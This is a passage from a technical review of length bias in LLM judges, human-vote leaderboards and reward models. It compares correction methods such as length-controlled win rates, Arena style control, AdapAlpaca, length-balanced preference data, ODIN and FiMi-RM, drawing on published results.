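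The ranking seems to depend less on the choice of judge. The same five models kept their order when Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. But their scores changed a lot. Mistral Large scored 28.2% with Claude as the judge and 45.5% when it judged itself, so length-controlled win rates from different judges aren't comparable.

### Length in the human votes

In August 2024, LMSYS measured how much length matters to Arena's voters by adding style features to the Bradley–Terry regression that turns votes into scores. The features are the differences between two answers in token length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature has one coefficient shared by all models, and the model scores from this fit determine the "style-controlled" ranking.

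| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has the largest effect. Assuming the features are scaled to a standard deviation of one, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival wins about 56% of the time, while an answer with one standard deviation more lists wins less than 51% of the time. Lists look more important when the regression leaves out length, presumably because answers with many lists also tend to be long.

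Controlling for length alone moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 15th place, and adding the formatting features moved it to 18th. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 8th with length alone and to 11th with both length and formatting. Formatting mattered more for Claude 3 Opus, which rose from 16th to 14th when the regression controlled only for length, but to 8th when it controlled only for formatting. A feature with a small coefficient can still affect a model's rank if the model differs enough from its competitors on that feature.

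These coefficients show that the ordinary Arena ranking substantially rewards whatever goes along with length. They don't show that voters are biased, because some longer answers win by containing more of what the voter wanted. LMSYS describes the analysis as observational for this reason and hoped to follow up with randomized trials of length and formatting. Comparing AlpacaEval with the style-controlled ranking would partly avoid the ordinary ranking's reward for length, but both would then rely on a regression that can mistake useful content for length, so they could agree by making the same error.

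Style control remains part of the leaderboard in 2026. Arena is now a company separate from LMSYS. Under an earlier name, LMArena, it released its ranking code as a package called Arena-Rank, which includes the extension for style features. The package still contains the ranking pipeline, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy page updated in April 2026. Arena's public dataset includes the text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, so readers can see how much the adjustment changes them.

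The weight on length may not carry over from one kind of task to another. In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat. The search leaderboard went back to a plain Bradley–Terry fit, without style control, by default while the company studied the difference.

Arena has also used this method to control for things other than length. In May 2026 it began counting votes from battles that interrupt an ordinary conversation with a single model. Voters in these battles favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to, so Arena added a term for each bias to the regression. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emoji counts and emotional tone to the style features. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), from the data company Scale AI, describes a rival human-vote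 ranking that controls for length, formatting and how long each answer took to load. Controlling for loading time is easy to justify because a slow server doesn't make an answer worse, but length is a harder case because it is part of what the user receives.

### Separating information from length

Hu and colleagues try to explain why longer answers win. They assume that the quality a judge perceives is the sum of two parts:

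$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

Here $z$ is the response, $x$ the instruction and $e$ the judge. $D$ is desirability, the probability that the judge finds the response acceptable. It depends on things like correctness, consistency and toxicity, and not on length. $H$ is what Hu and colleagues call information mass, the amount of information in the response. They measure it by conditional entropy, and it tends to grow with length.

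The first experiment varied desirability and kept entropy roughly constant. When prompted to write answers that were biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail, GPT-4 won far less than 50% against its normal answers in every case. Prompts for relevant or logical answers raised the win rate above 50%. Pasting the same answer three times in a row, which triples the length without adding information, lowered the win rate.

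The second experiment varied the amount of information. Detailed answers had more entropy than normal ones and beat them, while concise answers had less and lost. Together, the experiments suggest that length helps with the GPT-4 judge mainly when it adds content. Repetition and irrelevant padding don't help, at least in these crude forms.

The decomposition is less well supported than the experiments. Hu and colleagues assume that its two parts are additive. Entropy is also a poor measure of usefulness, because an answer full of unrelated detail can have as much entropy as a good one. Their first experiment depends on this being possible.

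Their proposed benchmark, AdapAlpaca, doesn't depend on the decomposition being exact. It compares each answer with a reference from the same 200-word band, as described in the previous section. Because it doesn't use a regression, it involves no extrapolation and has no length coefficient to exploit. In one example, where the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, the GPT-4 judge preferred an answer of more than 500 words to AlpacaEval's much shorter reference, while people preferred the reference. When the reference was about as long as the answer, the judge and the people agreed.

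Hu and colleagues tested this more broadly with 25 people who worked in the technology industry and knew language models well. Five of them judged each pair of answers, side by side and in random order. The table shows how many percentage points the automatic scores were from the human win rate. The last column compares the judge with people who saw the same length-matched pairs.

| Model and prompt | Human win rate | Raw gap | LC gap | Gap on matched pairs |
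|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 10.8% | +5.2 | +24.4 | −1.1 |
| GPT-4, detailed | 61.6% | +4.2 | −7.5 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4, quality enhancement | 66.7% | +3.5 | −17.3 | −1.1 |
| Llama-3-70B, concise | 5.7% | +5.4 | +20.1 | −1.1 |
| Llama-3-70B, detailed | 46.1% | +4.7 | −7.5 | +1.0 |
| Llama-3-70B, quality enhancement | 53.5% | +3.0 | −10.9 | −0.7 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, concise | 9.2% | +4.0 | +21.8 | −1.2 |
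| Qwen1.5-72B, detailed | 45.5% | −2.8 | −7.0 | −1.1 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, quality enhancement | 46.6% | +2.3 | −6.0 | +0.8 |

The large gaps in the length-controlled column are weaker evidence against the regression than Hu and colleagues suggest. The raters compared concise answers with a much longer baseline, whereas the length-controlled win rate estimates what would happen at equal length, so the two numbers should differ. The table does show that these raters liked detailed answers nearly as much as the raw GPT-4 judge did, so whether the correction is an improvement depends on whether that preference was justified.

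A fairer test compares the length-controlled win rate with the human win rate on matched pairs. For seven of the nine rows, the two are within 10 points of each other. The exceptions are the concise answers from Llama and Qwen. The regression gives them win rates of 25.7% and 31.0%, but people preferred them to matched references only 7.2% and 8.6% of the time. The correction therefore appears to greatly overrate short answers from these models, though part of the discrepancy may come from the width of the bands. The references in the shortest band average 146 words, so a 40-word answer is still compared with a much longer one.

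AdapAlpaca can also be used to estimate how much of a training gain comes from length. Hu and colleagues scored three sizes of the open model TÜLU 2 before and after DPO, which made its answers roughly 40% longer. Raw win rates on AlpacaEval rose by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points for the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. Against references of similar length, they rose by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. So 68% to 84% of the improvement remained, a more favorable result for preference training than Singhal and colleagues found with PPO. The comparison relies heavily on GPT-4, which wrote all the references and judged the answers.

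### AlpacaEval and current models

AlpacaEval is probably no longer informative for ranking the strongest models of 2026. Its baseline and judge date from late 2023, and newer OpenAI models had already passed the baseline by mid-2024. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* lists length-controlled win rates of 57.5% for GPT-4o and 55.0% for the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. In September 2026, Arena added models that are several generations newer, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon.

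A fixed baseline compresses differences in win rate between models that are far above it. An advantage of 1 in log-odds separates two models by 23 points if the weaker one is level with the baseline (50% against 73%). If the weaker model is already 3 units ahead, the same advantage separates them by less than 3 points (95.3% against 98.2%), a gap that the errors described above can easily hide. The instructions are also fairly simple, as Dubois and colleagues acknowledge. When every strong model can answer them correctly, the judge can compare little except style and level of detail. The 0.98 correlation doesn't extend to these models either, since it comes from a leaderboard of March 2024.

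AlpacaEval is still useful for the narrower purpose of comparing versions of a small open model that start from the same weights, which is how training papers mostly use it. Win rates are then usually well below the maximum, and many other differences between models cancel out. But an improvement of two or three points is hard to interpret unless the versions write answers of similar length, because changing the length alone can have a larger effect.

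A model's win rate may also rise without improvement on any other measure. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared language-model judges' preferences with more concrete measures of alignment on a large collection of benchmarks and found no correlation. Correcting for length removes one reason for that mismatch, but a judge can still reward a confident tone or attractive formatting over a correct answer.

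## Preference data balanced or matched for length

Length-controlled win rates correct a judge's verdicts after the judge has made them. A reward model developer can intervene earlier by changing the preference pairs so that length no longer predicts which response raters chose. The toy reward model that scores only length would have learned a weight of zero if raters had chosen the longer response half the time.

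### What balancing equalizes

In the simplest version, the chosen response is the longer one in exactly half of the pairs. If it is longer in 60 pairs and shorter in 40, the developer can drop 20 of the 60 at random, or keep all 60 and weight each by 2/3 in the loss. Equal counts aren't enough, as six invented pairs show.

| Pair | Prompt asks for | Chosen (tokens) | Rejected (tokens) | Gap | Equal counts | Equal gaps |
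|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Explanation | 320 | 120 | +200 | keep | drop |
| B | Explanation | 290 | 90 | +200 | keep | drop |
| C | Explanation | 140 | 120 | +20 | drop | keep |
| D | Explanation | 130 | 110 | +20 | drop | keep |
| E | Fact | 20 | 40 | −20 | keep | keep |
| F | Fact | 30 | 50 | −20 | keep | keep |

When trained on all six pairs, the length-only reward model learns a weight of about 2.0 per 100 tokens. If random dropping removes C and D, the chosen response is longer in two of the remaining pairs and shorter in the other two. The weight is still about 1.4, because rewarding length lowers the loss a lot on A and B and raises it only a little on E and F.

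Singhal and colleagues avoid this by balancing the length differences. They sort pairs by length difference into bins 10 tokens wide. If the chosen response is 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it is 20 tokens shorter, they randomly drop the excess pairs, and they do the same for every other difference. In the example, this leaves C, D, E and F, and the weight is exactly zero.

The longer response still wins on every explanation prompt and the shorter one on every factual prompt, so a reward model that takes the prompt into account can predict all four labels from length. Users may even want longer explanations and shorter factual answers. Balancing within each type of prompt would remove this pattern, but in this example it would leave no pairs. The four remaining pairs also differ in length by at most 20 tokens, so they don't directly train the reward model to compare a 100-token response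 with a 300-token one, and a policy in training can easily produce both.

Matching within length bands has the same drawback. The developer keeps only pairs whose responses fall in the same band, such as 100 to 200 tokens. This rules out large differences in length, but one response can still be nearly twice as long as the other, and the raters may have chosen the longer one more often.

Both methods also throw away pairs in which the longer response won because it was better.

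### Balancing on three datasets

Singhal and colleagues balanced all three of their datasets for length by dropping at least 11% of the WebGPT pairs, 19% of the Stack pairs and 26% of the RLCD pairs.

They also added 25% more data through random pairing, which pairs a rejected response with the chosen response to an unrelated prompt and labels the rejected one as preferred. The method doesn't target length, but chosen responses tend to be longer, so the losing response in many of the new pairs is probably long and irrelevant.

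| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy, balanced | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Accuracy, random pairing | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80.0% |
| Within-prompt correlation, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation, balanced | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Correlation, random pairing | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Policy's average tokens, before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
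| Tokens, trained on original reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Tokens, trained on balanced reward | – | 148 | 82 |
| Tokens, trained on random-pairing reward | 139 | 256 | 112 |
| Win rate against original-reward policy, balanced | – | 57% | 44% |
| Win rate against original-reward policy, random pairing | 49% | 58% | 44% |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the positive correlation with length and almost all of the accuracy, so the reward model had apparently learned very little besides length. After balancing, it did worse than always picking the longer response, which is right 55.7% of the time. On Stack, the correlation also disappeared, but accuracy was still 61.9%, slightly better than the 59.6% that length alone would give, so the model must have learned something else.

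RLCD is the exception, since balancing the data barely changed the correlation between length and reward. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias is harder to remove than the imbalance in the data suggests. Another possibility is that the reward model trained on balanced data rewards something like level of detail. Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation on eight new responses to each prompt, not on the training pairs. Detail could predict the label in pairs of equal length, and a reward model that learned to favor it could still score longer responses higher when a model writes freely.

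Balancing had equally uneven effects on the trained policies. On Stack, the policy trained on the balanced reward produced shorter responses than its starting model and still beat the policy trained on the original reward, whose responses were 70% longer. On RLCD, balancing made the responses slightly shorter and worse. Singhal and colleagues report no policy result for balancing on WebGPT, the dataset where length mattered most.

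The correlation also poorly predicts how long a policy's responses will be. Random pairing on RLCD reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, but the resulting policy wrote longer responses than the original policy (112 tokens versus 94).

### A second attempt on WebGPT

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) repeated the balancing on WebGPT as a baseline for their method, which varies the weight on length from prompt to prompt. They used the same 10-token bins as Singhal and colleagues but started from Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama 2, instead of the original Llama. They also split the test pairs by whether the chosen response was longer.

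| | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.2% | 59.1% |
| Error rate when people chose the shorter response | 64.2% | 37.2% |
| Error rate when people chose the longer response | 19.5% | 44.3% |
| Rank correlation of reward and length | 0.51 | −0.11 |

The original reward model is right less than half the time on pairs where people preferred the shorter response. Balancing fixes that but more than doubles the errors on pairs where they preferred the longer one. Bu and colleagues call this overcorrection and attribute the balanced model's lower overall accuracy to it. But that lower accuracy also depends on the test set, in which people preferred the longer response more often. If both kinds of pairs counted equally, the original model would score 58.2% and the balanced one 59.2%. So whether balancing made this reward model worse depends on whether people had good reasons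 for choosing longer responses more often, which accuracy on their labels can't show.

Balancing lowered accuracy by 3.2 points here and by 8.9 points in the experiment by Singhal and colleagues, on the same dataset. Their test set had about 1,600 pairs, which gives each accuracy a standard error of roughly 1.2 points, so sampling noise alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The starting model may matter, since a better one might learn other features once length no longer predicts preference, but a larger model doesn't reliably lose less accuracy. Bu and colleagues also tried Llama-3-8B and the larger Vicuna-13B, where balancing lowered accuracy by 3.6 and 5.7 points. The loss probably depends on the training setup, so a figure from one paper can't be applied to another.

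The reduction in correlation also transfers poorly to other datasets. When Bu and colleagues tested the reward models on dialogue data from outside WebGPT, the balanced model had a correlation of 0.32, compared with −0.11 on WebGPT. This fits Lamparth and colleagues' warning that a correction can look complete on the data used to check it but behave differently on a policy's responses.

Bu and colleagues then used PPO to train policies on the original and balanced rewards. Responses averaged 198 tokens for the starting model, 261 for the original-reward policy and 125 for the balanced-reward policy. With GPT-4o as the judge, the balanced-reward policy won 25% of its comparisons with the original-reward policy, tied 30% and lost 45%.

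Part of that loss may come from the judge's own preference for length, since the winning policy wrote twice as much. On prompts where people had chosen the longer response in the data, the balanced-reward policy lost 56% of the time and won 20%. On the other prompts, it lost 34% and won 30%. The balanced-reward policy also did better against this opponent than the starting model did (16% wins and 50% losses) while writing much less, so training on the balanced reward did help.

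### Writing new pairs

Balancing can only select from existing pairs. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, had GPT-4o-mini write new pairs, some with similar content but different lengths and others with similar lengths but different content. Two responses count as equally long if they fall in the same one of five length bands, divided at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens.

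The rewrites started from 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred response was the longer one. Some prompts were meant to change only the length, using filler sentences, redundant phrases, paraphrases or a different format. Others were meant to change only the content by removing details, swapping facts, elaborating, or turning figurative language into literal statements. This produced about 945,000 rewritten responses.

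Kim and colleagues used the first kind to look for length bias. Suppose a reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B. GPT-4o-mini writes several versions of A at B's length, and the reward model compares each of them with B. If more than half of these comparisons reverse the original preference, the pair counts as length-biased. 47.4% of the pairs were length-biased. For most pairs, the preference reversed in either almost all of the comparisons or almost none.

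For each biased pair, Kim and colleagues add B to the training data as the chosen response and a shortened A that lost to B as the rejected one. They also add pairs in which the original response is chosen over a version with altered content. The final set has 412,286 pairs.

The new labels are the weakest part of the method. A reversal shows that the reward model's preference depended on length, but it doesn't show that B is better. A was labeled better in the original dataset, perhaps for good reason, and if the shortened A keeps whatever made it better, the new label is wrong. Some of the altered-content pairs look doubtful too. In one example, the original response discusses a musician's albums and the "elaboration" names two hit songs from them, yet versions like this count as worse than the original in the training data.

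Kim and colleagues retrained an existing 3-billion-parameter reward model on the new pairs. RewardBench and its harder successor, RewardBench 2, are standard tests in which a reward model must pick the best response. The last test below uses Arena votes in which people preferred a response at least two length bands shorter than the other one.

| Test | Random guessing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
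| RewardBench (two responses) | 50% | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| RewardBench 2 (four responses) | 25% | 29.3% | 27.6% |
| Arena votes for the much shorter response | 50% | 24.9% | 49.3% |

The paper reports that the original model averages 25.0% on RewardBench 2, but the five category scores it lists average 29.3%. By the second figure, the original model scores higher than the retrained model, not lower.

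The large gain in the last row shows that the model no longer favors long responses, but random scores would produce the same result, and a model that always preferred the shorter response would get 100%. After retraining, all three scores are close to chance. On RewardBench's chat category, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. Kim and colleagues conclude that their method reduces length bias without hurting general performance, but this reward model's general performance was already weak before retraining.

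The policies look better. Kim and colleagues trained one with the retrained reward model and another with a reward model trained from a base language model on the new pairs. Responses from both were about half as long as those from a policy trained with the original reward model. Their raw win rates against Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval's prompts were about 31% and 33%, up from 28%. The length-controlled win rates rose much more, from 19% to 36% and 37%. The raw gain is small but more convincing, because a judge's usual preference for longer responses would work against it.

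Brevity alone probably doesn't explain the gain. A policy trained with a reimplementation of ODIN wrote responses of similar length but won only 11% of the time, although its training settings differed. It is unclear how reward models this close to chance could produce better policies. The evaluation is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes Llama-2-7B-chat as the opponent in some places and as the judge in others.

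### Why a new length usually means new content

All of these constructed pairs depend on a rewriter that can change one thing at a time, which is especially hard to do with length. Cutting a response in half removes content unless half of it was filler. Doubling it means adding facts, repetition or empty phrases, all of which affect the response's quality.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a lengthened answer about the benefits of exercise. The short version lists better cardiovascular health, stronger muscles and less stress. The long version is wordier and also recommends at least 30 minutes of aerobic exercise a day, suggests jogging or cycling, and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. A reward model that prefers the long version could be responding to its length or to the extra information.

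Rewriting can also change the tone. In one example from Kim and colleagues, "You're right" becomes "You're absolutely right, it is indeed true", which sounds more certain and more eager to agree. A reward model trained to treat the two versions as equivalent learns to ignore some differences in confidence as well as the difference in length.

Kim and colleagues check their rewrites with a classifier that predicts whether two responses have the same content. They took its training labels from the rewriting prompts, without any human judgment of meaning. Every response from a "change the length" prompt was labeled as having the same content, and every response from a "change the content" prompt was labeled as different. The classifier therefore learned to recognize which prompt had produced a rewrite, so the fact that it kept about 99% of them is little evidence that the content survived.

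*RATE* deals with part of this problem by rewriting twice and comparing the two rewritten versions, which cancels side effects that are the same in both directions. For example, GPT-4o tends to fix typos whatever the instruction, and the comparison cancels that effect. Lost and added content may not cancel, because a rewriter removes details when it shortens a response and adds them when it lengthens one.

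The method used to measure length bias can change the conclusions about a finished reward model. *RATE* compared a widely used reward model with a successor that the company NCSOFT had designed to reduce several biases, including length bias. With double rewriting, the improvement on length was smaller than a simple comparison of long and short responses suggested, and the successor may have started to penalize complexity.

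Human judgments can help compensate for imperfect rewrites. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgments on each of 100 rewritten pairs per feature and measured how often reward models disagreed with the majority. A reward model that prefers a longer version is therefore not counted as wrong if most people also judged it better.

They build their training data less carefully. They take pairs in which neither response is especially long, have GPT-4o lengthen the rejected one, and keep the original labels, so the longer response is the rejected one in every new pair. They mix in ordinary pairs from Arena to limit side effects. The reward models' disagreement with people about length fell by only 3.4 percentage points, and average RewardBench scores hardly changed. When they used the same method to penalize list formatting, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the reward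 models had favored lists about as much as people did before the correction.

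## Reward models with separate length and quality components

Balancing, matching and rewriting all change the preference data. A developer can instead keep the original pairs and change the reward model so that it produces two scores that add up to the total reward. One score is meant to capture the effect of length, and the other to measure quality. The developer trains both on the same preferences, then discards the length score so that the policy learns only from the quality score.

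### Preferences do not determine the split

Write the total reward as $r = r^Q + r^L$, for quality and length. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the total, and for any function $g$ of the prompt and response,

$$r^Q + r^L = (r^Q + g) + (r^L - g)$$

Both splits give every choice the same probability, so no amount of preference data can favor one over the other. In the toy case from the first section, raters chose the longer response 60% of the time and the reward gap was 0.41. Here are three ways to divide that gap:

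| Length part | Quality part | Total | Preference after discarding the length part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | None |
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 | Longer response |
| 1.00 | −0.59 | 0.41 | Shorter response |

All three fit the data equally well but would train very different policies, which statisticians call an identification problem. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts from the general problem that, without further assumptions, the hidden factors that produced the data usually can't be recovered from it. So every method that separates length from quality has to assume something about what counts as length, and it may remove some real quality along with the length.

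### Two heads on shared features

*ODIN* gives the reward model two linear output layers instead of one. These layers, called heads, have weights $W_Q$ and $W_L$, and both read the network's last hidden state $h$. The ranking loss applies to the sum of their scores:

$$\mathcal{L}^R = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r^Q(x,y_w) + r^L(x,y_w) - r^Q(x,y_l) - r^L(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Both heads are linear, so the sum is $(W_Q + W_L)h$, which a single head could also produce. The ranking loss therefore leaves the division between the heads open, and two more losses have to settle it. The length loss is

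$$\mathcal{L}^L = \big|\rho(r^Q, \mathrm{len})\big| - \rho(r^L, \mathrm{len})$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over a training batch. It reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head correlates perfectly with length and the quality head doesn't correlate with it at all. Training usually spreads a batch over several processors, and ODIN pools the scores and lengths from all of them before calculating the correlation.

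The orthogonality loss, $\mathcal{L}^O = |W_Q W_L^{\top}|$, pushes the two heads to use perpendicular directions of the hidden state. Without it, both heads could rely on mostly the same features.

A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both of these losses, since it would be uncorrelated with length and perpendicular to everything. It would also be useless. ODIN prevents this with weight normalization, which rescales each head's weights before calculating the scores and losses, so the head can change direction but can't shrink to nothing. The full loss is

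$$\mathcal{L}^R + \lambda_L\big[\mathcal{L}^L(x,y_w) + \mathcal{L}^L(x,y_l)\big] + \lambda_O\,\mathcal{L}^O$$

with both $\lambda$ values set to 1. The assumption that settles the split is that quality has no linear correlation with length across the training responses.

### Zero correlation without equal treatment

*ODIN* trained its reward models from the chat model Vicuna-7B on 22,065 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. People preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. The last row of the table can be calculated from the accuracies and this 66%.

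| | Ordinary reward model | Quality head without orthogonality loss | Quality head with all losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with length (Kendall) | 0.42 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy, chosen response longer | 86.8% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy, rejected response longer | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.4% |
| Pairs in which the model prefers the longer response | 78% | 74% | 73% |

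The correlation disappears, and accuracy falls by less than one point. But when raters preferred the shorter response, the quality head still scores it higher less than half the time. Across all pairs, the quality head scores the longer response higher 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. Raters preferred the longer response in 66% of pairs.

A likely reason is that the length loss compares responses to different prompts. As written, it calculates one correlation among the chosen responses in a batch and another among the rejected ones, so it never compares the two responses to the same prompt. Four invented scores show how much this leaves open:

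| Prompt | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 |
| A | 200 | 1 |
| B | 300 | −0.5 |
| B | 400 | 0.5 |

The longer response wins on both prompts, but the correlation between score and length is zero because the scores for prompt B are lower overall. The ranking loss allows this because it only compares responses to the same prompt. A reward model can therefore reach zero correlation by lowering its scores on prompts that get long answers, without changing how it ranks the answers to each prompt.

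The unequal accuracies are weaker evidence of bias than they look, though. Suppose the longer response really is better in 80% of pairs, and raters pick the better response 80% of the time. They then choose the longer one in 68% of pairs, about as often as in OpenAssistant. A perfect scorer would agree with them on 94% of the pairs where they chose the longer response, but on only 50% of the others, because half of the raters' choices of the shorter response would be mistakes. The test therefore can't show how much of the remaining preference for long responses is bias, but it does show that accuracy can differ greatly between the two kinds of pairs even when the correlation is zero.

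### Policies at equal length

The policies trained on ODIN's quality head provide better evidence. *ODIN* trained many of them with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4 compared their answers to 300 prompts with those of Vicuna-7B, the starting model, and judged each pair in both orders. The paper compared methods by the best win score each reached at a given average length, so no method could gain an advantage just by writing longer answers.

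ODIN's best policies scored higher than those trained on the ordinary reward model at every average length from 210 tokens up (the starting model averages 220). They did so even though the competing runs also used reward clipping and length penalties and had a larger tuning budget. The larger budget put ODIN at a disadvantage, because taking the best of many runs favors the method with more runs.

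Eight college students also compared policies trained with ODIN against policies trained on the ordinary reward model with a length penalty. They compared policies at average lengths of roughly 220, 238 and 265 tokens, using 60 prompts per comparison and at least three ratings per pair. The students preferred ODIN at all three lengths, by a larger margin at the longer ones. They were told to value directness and brevity, which matters less when the average lengths match, but two answers to the same prompt could still differ a lot in length.

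One prompt asked the policies to prove that 3 + 5 = 9. The ODIN policy rejected the claim and gave the correct sum in 18 tokens. The length-penalty policy gave the same correction in 69 tokens, adding that this is a basic math fact and offering further help. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the policies trained with and without ODIN scored within a point of each other at similar lengths. ODIN therefore seems to improve how the policy writes rather than what it can do.

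### Letting a weaker model absorb length

ODIN's length head has to match measured lengths, but a method from the year before does not use them. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) train a 7-billion-parameter reward model together with a 560-million-parameter one, and discard the small one before policy training. They assume that a weak model will learn simple patterns such as length and leave the harder ones to the large model. To encourage this, they train the small model with a higher learning rate and add random noise to its input, which blurs the meaning of the text but not its length.

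The combination is a product of experts, which multiplies the two models' outputs. For a choice between two options, this usually means adding their log-odds. Suppose the small model favors the chosen response by 2 units of log-odds because it is longer. Before the large model contributes anything, the combined model already gives the chosen response a probability of 88%, so the large model's training signal from this pair is 0.12, compared with 0.5 if it were trained alone. If the small model favors the rejected response by 2 units, the signal is 0.88. The large model therefore learns mostly from pairs that the small one gets wrong.

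The assumption holds only if the small model is weak enough. Shen and colleagues tried four sizes, and the discarded model's accuracy was always within a percentage point of that of the model they kept. At 560 million parameters, the discarded model scored 56.4%, about what length alone would achieve on this kind of data. At 7.1 billion it scored 66.7%, so it must have learned a good deal about quality, and discarding it could lose some of that.

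The method reduced length bias but did not remove it, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. The Pearson correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for one reward model, from 0.28 to 0.22 for another and from 0.18 to 0.15 for a third. In one experiment, PPO lengthened the policy's responses by 34% with the ordinary reward and by 14% with the debiased reward. Human raters gave the policy trained on the debiased reward a win rate of 57.5% against the one trained on the ordinary reward, counting ties as half.

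In another run, the policy was trained with only the small model's reward. Its responses became as long as those of a policy trained with the ordinary reward, but a separate reward model scored them below the starting model's responses. The small model seems to have rewarded length without much quality, at least in this run.

### Length effects that are not straight lines

A Pearson correlation can miss a strong effect of length. If the reward is 0 at 50 tokens, 1 at 150 and 0 again at 250, the correlation is zero even though length determines the reward. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* addresses this with FiMi-RM, a method in which a small network learns the shape of the effect.

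Training has three stages. The first trains an ordinary reward model, bias included. In the second, a small network receives only the response's length, encoded as 32 sine and cosine values of different frequencies, and learns to output a number $\hat r$ that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward. In the third, the reward model trains on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} + \big|\rho(r, \hat r)\big|$$

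so it has to keep predicting preferences while becoming uncorrelated with whatever the small network has learned. The two models take turns every eight steps, which lets the small network find any new dependence on length that the reward model develops.

The learned curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. Subtracting a fixed amount per token would therefore correct short responses too little or long ones too much.

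FiMi-RM assumes more than ODIN does. If no function of length correlates with the reward, the average reward is the same at every length. In the earlier example with the Berlin Wall and the legislative process, the scorer that treated equal content equally averaged 0.5 on the 10-token answers and 1 on the 210-token answers. FiMi-RM would push the two averages together, although they differed because of a real difference in quality.

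The table compares reward models trained from Qwen2.5-7B. On this dataset, raters chose the longer response in about 59% of the pairs whose responses differed in length. For the DPO rows, each reward model relabeled 8,000 preference pairs, and DPO trained a policy on the new labels. GPT-4 judged all the answers against those of the starting model.

| | Ordinary | ODIN | FiMi-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
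| Accuracy, chosen response longer | 80.7% | 78.6% | 73.6% |
| Accuracy, rejected response longer | 56.9% | 59.5% | 65.7% |
| Pairs in which the model prefers the longer response | 65% | 63% | 58% |
| Best-of-8: raw win rate | 73.8% | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Best-of-8: LC win rate | 68.3% | 71.4% | 72.6% |
| Best-of-8: average tokens | 148 | 115 | 125 |
| DPO: raw win rate | 61.7% | 63.2% | 67.3% |
| DPO: LC win rate | 58.6% | 58.9% | 62.2% |
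| DPO: average tokens | 254 | 244 | 174 |

FiMi-RM preferred the longer response about as often as people did. Its accuracies on the two kinds of pairs are also much closer together, but for the reason given above, that doesn't prove it is less biased. The DPO results are more persuasive, because the raw win rate, which tends to favor long answers, rose by almost 6 points while responses became 31% shorter. FiMi-RM's lead over ODIN in best-of-8 selection is only about one point and could easily be noise. FiMi-RM also had the highest win rates with another starting model, Gemma-2-9B.

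Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, likewise look for any kind of dependence on length, but they compare the two responses within each pair. Their label $b$ records whether the chosen response is the longer one. The aim is to maximize

$$I(\text{preference};\,\text{prompt and responses}) - \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\, b)$$

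where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Neither term can be computed exactly, so the method relies on bounds. A small classifier tries to predict $b$ from the difference between the two responses' hidden states, and the reward model learns to make that prediction fail. The reward comes from those hidden states, so it can't contain more information about $b$ than they do. The assumption is that a preference should reveal nothing about which response was longer.

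The measured effect on the reward model was small. On RM-Bench, a test for reward models, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.533 for the ordinary model to 0.468. The ordinary model's strong correlation is surprising, because the chosen responses in its training data were on average 84 tokens shorter than the rejected ones. Li and colleagues attribute it to the Bradley–Terry loss, which they say makes the model learn simple patterns too easily. But some of the correlation could also come from longer test responses being better.

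After PPO, the debiased policy averaged 66.2 over nine benchmarks, against 62.8 for the baseline. About three quarters of that difference comes from one trivia benchmark, and without it the averages are 67.5 and 66.6. The debiased policy also won 54.3% of comparisons with the baseline on a set of difficult chat prompts, and its responses were shorter, averaging 679 tokens against 754.

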